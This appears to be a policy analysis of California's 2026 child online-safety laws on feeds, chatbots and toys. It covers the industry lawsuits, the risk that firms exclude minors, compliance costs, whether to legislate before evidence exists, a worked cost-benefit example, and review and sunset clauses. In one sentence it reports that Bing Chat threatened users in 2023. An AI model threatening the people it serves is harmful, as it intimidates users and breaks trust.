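On November 4, 2026, Google and Meta filed separate federal suits against AB 1709 in the Northern District of California, and TikTok filed one in the Central District. All three companies ask the courts to stop California from enforcing the challenged provisions against their services. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

The companies rely on both the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. According to the Dispute Index, Google uses Section 230 to challenge the rules on both feeds and autoplay, but its free speech claim concerns only the feeds. Google also stresses parental choice, and TikTok says it would have to redesign its service for younger users.

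California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said it was reviewing the complaints and would defend the state's laws (Ortutay, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*). EPIC defended AB 1709 the day after the companies sued, arguing in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the suits mostly repeat arguments that Davila rejected in August. EPIC is largely right about the feeds, but Davila's decision was preliminary and did not concern a law that overrides parents.

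California would still have faced litigation if it had stayed with its lighter 2025 approach. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice is challenging AB 56, which only requires a health warning, on the ground that the state can't force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. Warning labels may be harder to defend than feed rules in one respect, because they compel a company to publish a particular message.

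### The risk that companies exclude children

The laws allow companies to exclude children, and sometimes make that the easier choice. AB 1709 requires a platform without a suitable version to delete the accounts of users under 16, and Adam's Law exempts chatbot operators from most of its duties if they don't admit minors.

According to Ortutay, Meta has warned that AB 1709 would force it either to drop features that it considers protective of teenagers or to "cut thousands of California teens off" from the people close to them. Companies have a reason to make such threats while suing. Meta's threat is hard to take at face value because its settlement with the states already commits it to similar changes to Instagram and Facebook. A large platform would also be reluctant to lose users who may stay for decades.

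Companies sometimes remove children, as they did in Florida, but Florida's law was aimed at accounts. California gives platforms a clear alternative to removal. Smaller platforms with few young users seem more likely to exclude them, because building a second version may cost more than those users bring in.

Minors also seem more likely to lose access to chatbots. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, predicted that vague duties would lead companies to overcorrect and make companions harder for minors to use. Character.AI did exclude minors, but it seems to have done so because of lawsuits rather than design rules.

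How much a child loses by losing access depends on the product. Without ChatGPT, many teenagers would lose help with schoolwork. A child might be safer without a companion app that rarely detects a crisis, provided the child doesn't move to something worse. The isolated teenagers advocates worry about most could lose the most, since some have nobody nearby to talk to.

Excluding children also works poorly if the age check is weak. A 14-year-old on a phone registered to an adult could still open the chatbot, which would treat them as an adult. That child would be better off if the company admitted minors and applied some of the child protections to everyone.

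### What compliance would cost small firms

The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) estimates the average first-year cost of the proposed SB 976 rules for operators with the largest user bases at $82,707 for age assurance, $4,008 for parental consent and $5,490 for reporting. The total, $92,205, is trivial for Meta but could equal a year's salary at a startup.

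The notice gives no separate cost figure for small operators. The department acknowledges that they may face relatively higher costs at first, but expects prices to fall as outside companies compete to sell age checks. It considered exempting small firms but decided against it, reasoning that an addictive feed is no less harmful when a smaller company runs it. It also expects most businesses to rely on the device signal, which should be much cheaper than building their own system.

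These figures leave out lost advertising revenue, which may be the largest cost to a platform. If users spend less time on the service without a personalized feed, as they did in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, they will see fewer ads. That loss is partly the purpose of the law, but a small company may be less able to absorb it.

The estimates don't cover Adam's Law either. A small chatbot company is exempt from audits until 2032, but if it admits children, it still has to assess risks before each major release, build parental controls and maintain a crisis protocol. A company with ten employees may find it cheaper to exclude minors, while OpenAI already has many of the required features. Adam's Law could therefore leave teenagers with fewer chatbots, most of them made by large companies.

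## Is it reasonable to legislate before the results are in?

California's lawmakers knew they were acting on incomplete evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote, in its analysis of a chatbot bill that moved in parallel with Adam's Law, that the effects of turning to AI instead of human connection are not fully known for people, "and especially children". It added that many studies call for both more research and "meaningful guardrails". The committee and Shekhovtsova roughly agree about the evidence but disagree about what a legislature should do in the meantime.

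### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof could fall on the state, to show that a new rule is needed and likely to work, or on companies, to show that their products are safe, just as drug manufacturers must test medicines before selling them. AB 1064 came close to putting the burden on companies, and so does AB 56's warning that social media "has not been proven safe".

Either view leads to strange results if applied strictly. Nobody had outcome data on SB 243 before it passed, so a strict burden of proof on the state would have blocked even the law that the Reason Foundation praised. A strict burden on companies would keep any new product from children until someone had measured its long-term effects, which could take a decade.

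Researchers have mostly debated this question in relation to the most powerful AI models, not children's chatbots. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors, who wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Those 17 and three others wrote about the subject again in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. Eight of the 20 also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose leaders discussed it with Newsom.

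Newsom used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Signing the 2026 laws may have been consistent with that. SB 1047 was largely about catastrophes that nobody had observed, whereas by 2026 several families had sued over the deaths of children who used chatbots.

The more committal a law is, meaning the more it rules out, the more evidence it needs. The time limits in Adam's Law are not very committal, since a parent with a linked account can lift them. SB 867 bans a whole product, but the ban expires. AB 1709 overrides parents and has no end date, so by this standard it should have strong evidence. There is good evidence that personalized feeds keep people on a platform, but much weaker evidence that removing them would improve children's mental health.

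### The case for waiting

Laws are easier to pass than to repeal. A legislator who votes to loosen a child safety law risks blame for the next tragedy, even if the old rule would not have prevented it, and voting against a law named after a boy who died may be especially hard. California often revises its child safety laws, but it made both SB 243 and SB 976 stricter. Its clearest retreat was rewriting the Age-Appropriate Design Code, after courts had blocked much of the original.

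New rules also make old ones harder to evaluate, as will happen when many measures start on January 1, 2027. If other states copy an untested rule, they repeat any mistake in it. By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills specifically on chatbots, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

ITIF urges policymakers to "resist the urge to rush to regulate", but it also thinks recent suicides and violence establish "a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". It mainly objects that lawmakers are borrowing unsuitable tools from social media laws, such as age verification and vague definitions of harm. That is an argument for a different law, and a legislature could accept it without waiting for data on SB 243.

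### The case for acting

If a law works, each year of delay costs children a year of protection. Advocates have made that point forcefully, but Casper and colleagues add a less obvious one, which is that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. They divide regulation into two kinds:

- Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive.
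- Process regulation limits how developers do it. A requirement to print nutrition facts on the package is an example.

They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, because requirements to test, document and report help a government find out what it doesn't know. These rules also tend to be less of a burden if they turn out to be unnecessary.

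Companies have reasons not to volunteer the information. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also cite common legal advice that employees should not put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later find the document. Lawsuits can uncover such documents, but slowly. According to CalMatters, the states that sued Meta alleged that it kept promoting addictive features after the damage had become clear inside the company, and Meta settled only in August 2026.

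Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, when Congress was considering the risks of tobacco, a cancer doctor told it to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

"Always" goes too far, because a demand for proof doesn't have to cause much delay if somebody is working on the proof. The history of tobacco also doesn't show that Shekhovtsova is wrong. Casper and colleagues similarly criticize the 2024 article because five of its authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that it didn't disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't refute the argument.

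AB 1709 and SB 867 consist almost entirely of substantive rules. Adam's Law combines substantive rules, such as the time limits and the ban on simulated romance, with process rules, such as the risk assessments and audits. By Casper and colleagues' reasoning, the lack of evidence is a fair reason to hesitate over AB 1709 and the time limits, and a reason to start the audits as soon as possible.

The time limits start in July 2027, but large operators have until 2029 to complete their first audits. In the final months of negotiation, lawmakers kept the time limits but weakened the reporting rules.

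The process rules that survived are also weaker than those Casper and colleagues recommend for the most advanced AI systems. The researchers would have developers report periodically on how people use their systems and what effects this has, and give authorities unredacted documents. Adam's Law, as posted on GovBuddy, lets an operator redact trade secrets from the audit report it gives the attorney general, though it must explain why. The operator may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying.

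Critics of mandates may worry that reporting requirements will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. They are mostly right, but poor data, such as a bare count of crisis referrals, can also persuade people.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice between waiting and acting depends on. Suppose a law harms society by 1 unit a year through expense, lost privacy and inconvenience. If it works, it also produces 3 units of benefit a year, for a net gain of 2. If it doesn't work, society loses 1 a year. Suppose also that the law has a 50% chance of working and that lawmakers care about the next ten years.

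| Strategy | Total if the law works | Total if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now and never review | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × (−1) = −10 | 5 |
| Wait two years for a decisive answer, then act only if the law would work | 8 × 2 = 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Act now and repeal after two years if the law fails | 10 × 2 = 20 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | 9 |

The two outcomes are equally likely, so each option's average is half of one total plus half of the other. Waiting beats acting without a review by 3 units because it avoids ten years of a useless law if the law doesn't work. Acting with a review does slightly better than waiting because it gains two extra years of benefits if the law works and keeps a useless law in place for only two years if it doesn't.

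The advantage over waiting is only 1 unit, and it depends on the review leading to repeal if the law fails. If lawmakers repeal a failed law on time with probability *r*, acting now is worth 5 + 4*r*, which exceeds the 8 from waiting only if *r* is above 75%. Legislators may be reluctant to loosen child safety laws, so 75% seems optimistic unless the law forces a decision.

The example also assumes that a failed law wastes only the resources spent on it. Some rules, such as turning off chatbots' memory, might also do harm. If the total loss from a failed law were more than 2 a year instead of 1, waiting would be the better choice.

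Other changes favor acting. If a decisive answer took four years under either strategy, acting with a review would be worth 8 and waiting 6, because waiting gives up the benefits for longer. Acting with a review is still better than waiting if the law will probably fail, as long as its chance of working is above one in three.

### What would waiting teach?

Waiting two years for data on SB 243 wouldn't show whether the new law works, although the second strategy assumes it would. Good data would show how large the remaining problem was, which matters because a new law has less left to achieve if SB 243 already prevents most of the harm. But even complete data on crisis referrals and three-hour reminders wouldn't show whether a one-hour session limit helps a lonely 14-year-old.

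Someone has to try the limit before anyone can learn whether it works. A company could run a trial, or another state could go first. But if every state waits for another, the states will produce no evidence.

Suppose California waited two years, learned nothing about the new law, and then passed it without a review. The average would be 8 × 0.5 = 4, which is less than the 5 from acting immediately without a review. On these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to do research. Shekhovtsova's case would be stronger if it included a plan for that research.

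The third strategy has the same weakness. Passing a law produces useful data only if someone collects it. Without outcome data, lawmakers have no basis for deciding what to repeal, so the law is in practice the same as one without a review, and its value in the example falls from 9 back to 5.

*California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push* (Dinzeo, 2026) reported that lawmakers were applying lessons from years of litigation and earlier legislation. These lessons seem to have been mostly about which rules courts would allow and where the earlier laws had gaps. They matter because a law can't protect children if a court blocks it, but they aren't evidence of how the laws affect children.

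### Review and sunset clauses in the 2026 laws

A legislature can commit in advance to reviewing a law. An evaluation clause requires someone to measure the law's effects by a certain date. A sunset clause makes the law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The three 2026 laws on chatbots, feeds and toys make little use of either.

| Law | Expires | Evaluation of its effects on children | Other sources of information |
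|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Never | None required | Compliance audits, with short public summaries |
| AB 1709 | Never | None required | Yearly reports by an advisory commission |
| SB 867 | January 1, 2031 | None required | None |

SB 867's sunset will force lawmakers to make a decision, but it won't ensure that the decision is informed. They could renew the ban out of caution or let it lapse because they have moved on to other issues.

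The worked example shows why a sunset isn't enough by itself. If the invented law expired after two years whether or not it worked, its average value would be 2 × 0.5 = 1, much less than the 5 from keeping it without a review. Letting a good law lapse is also a mistake, so lawmakers need evidence of whether the law works before it expires.

The yearly reports of AB 1709's e-Safety Advisory Commission are closer to a review, but the Legislature doesn't have to respond to them. Whoever appoints a commission member can also dismiss that member at will, so a governor could remove four of the seven for unwelcome advice. An earlier version of the bill required the attorney general to consult the commission when writing regulations, but lawmakers removed that duty, according to successive digests on CalMatters.

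An earlier draft of AB 1709 let the attorney general change which platforms it covered, which a California Assembly analysis presented as a way to keep the bill "evergreen". The final law makes it easier to expand the rules than to narrow them. The attorney general can add addictive features and extend coverage to platforms that offer them to children, but has no express power to drop personalized feeds or autoplay from the list if research shows that removing them from platforms doesn't help. Only the Legislature or a court could do that.

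Lawmakers cut the attorney general's public report on the audits from Adam's Law. Starting in 2028, the report would have given them a regular occasion to reconsider the rules. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) predicted major annual costs for the report, which may be one reason lawmakers cut it. Cutting it could still be expensive if the state spends years enforcing a rule that doesn't work.

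The law does at least preserve some of the evidence. Operators subject to the audits must keep the full reports and supporting documents for as long as the chatbot is deployed, plus five years. A future legislature could give researchers access to those records, with protections for children's privacy, and make the time limits and the rule on memory expire soon after the first results were due. Children's existing protections would stay in force in the meantime.
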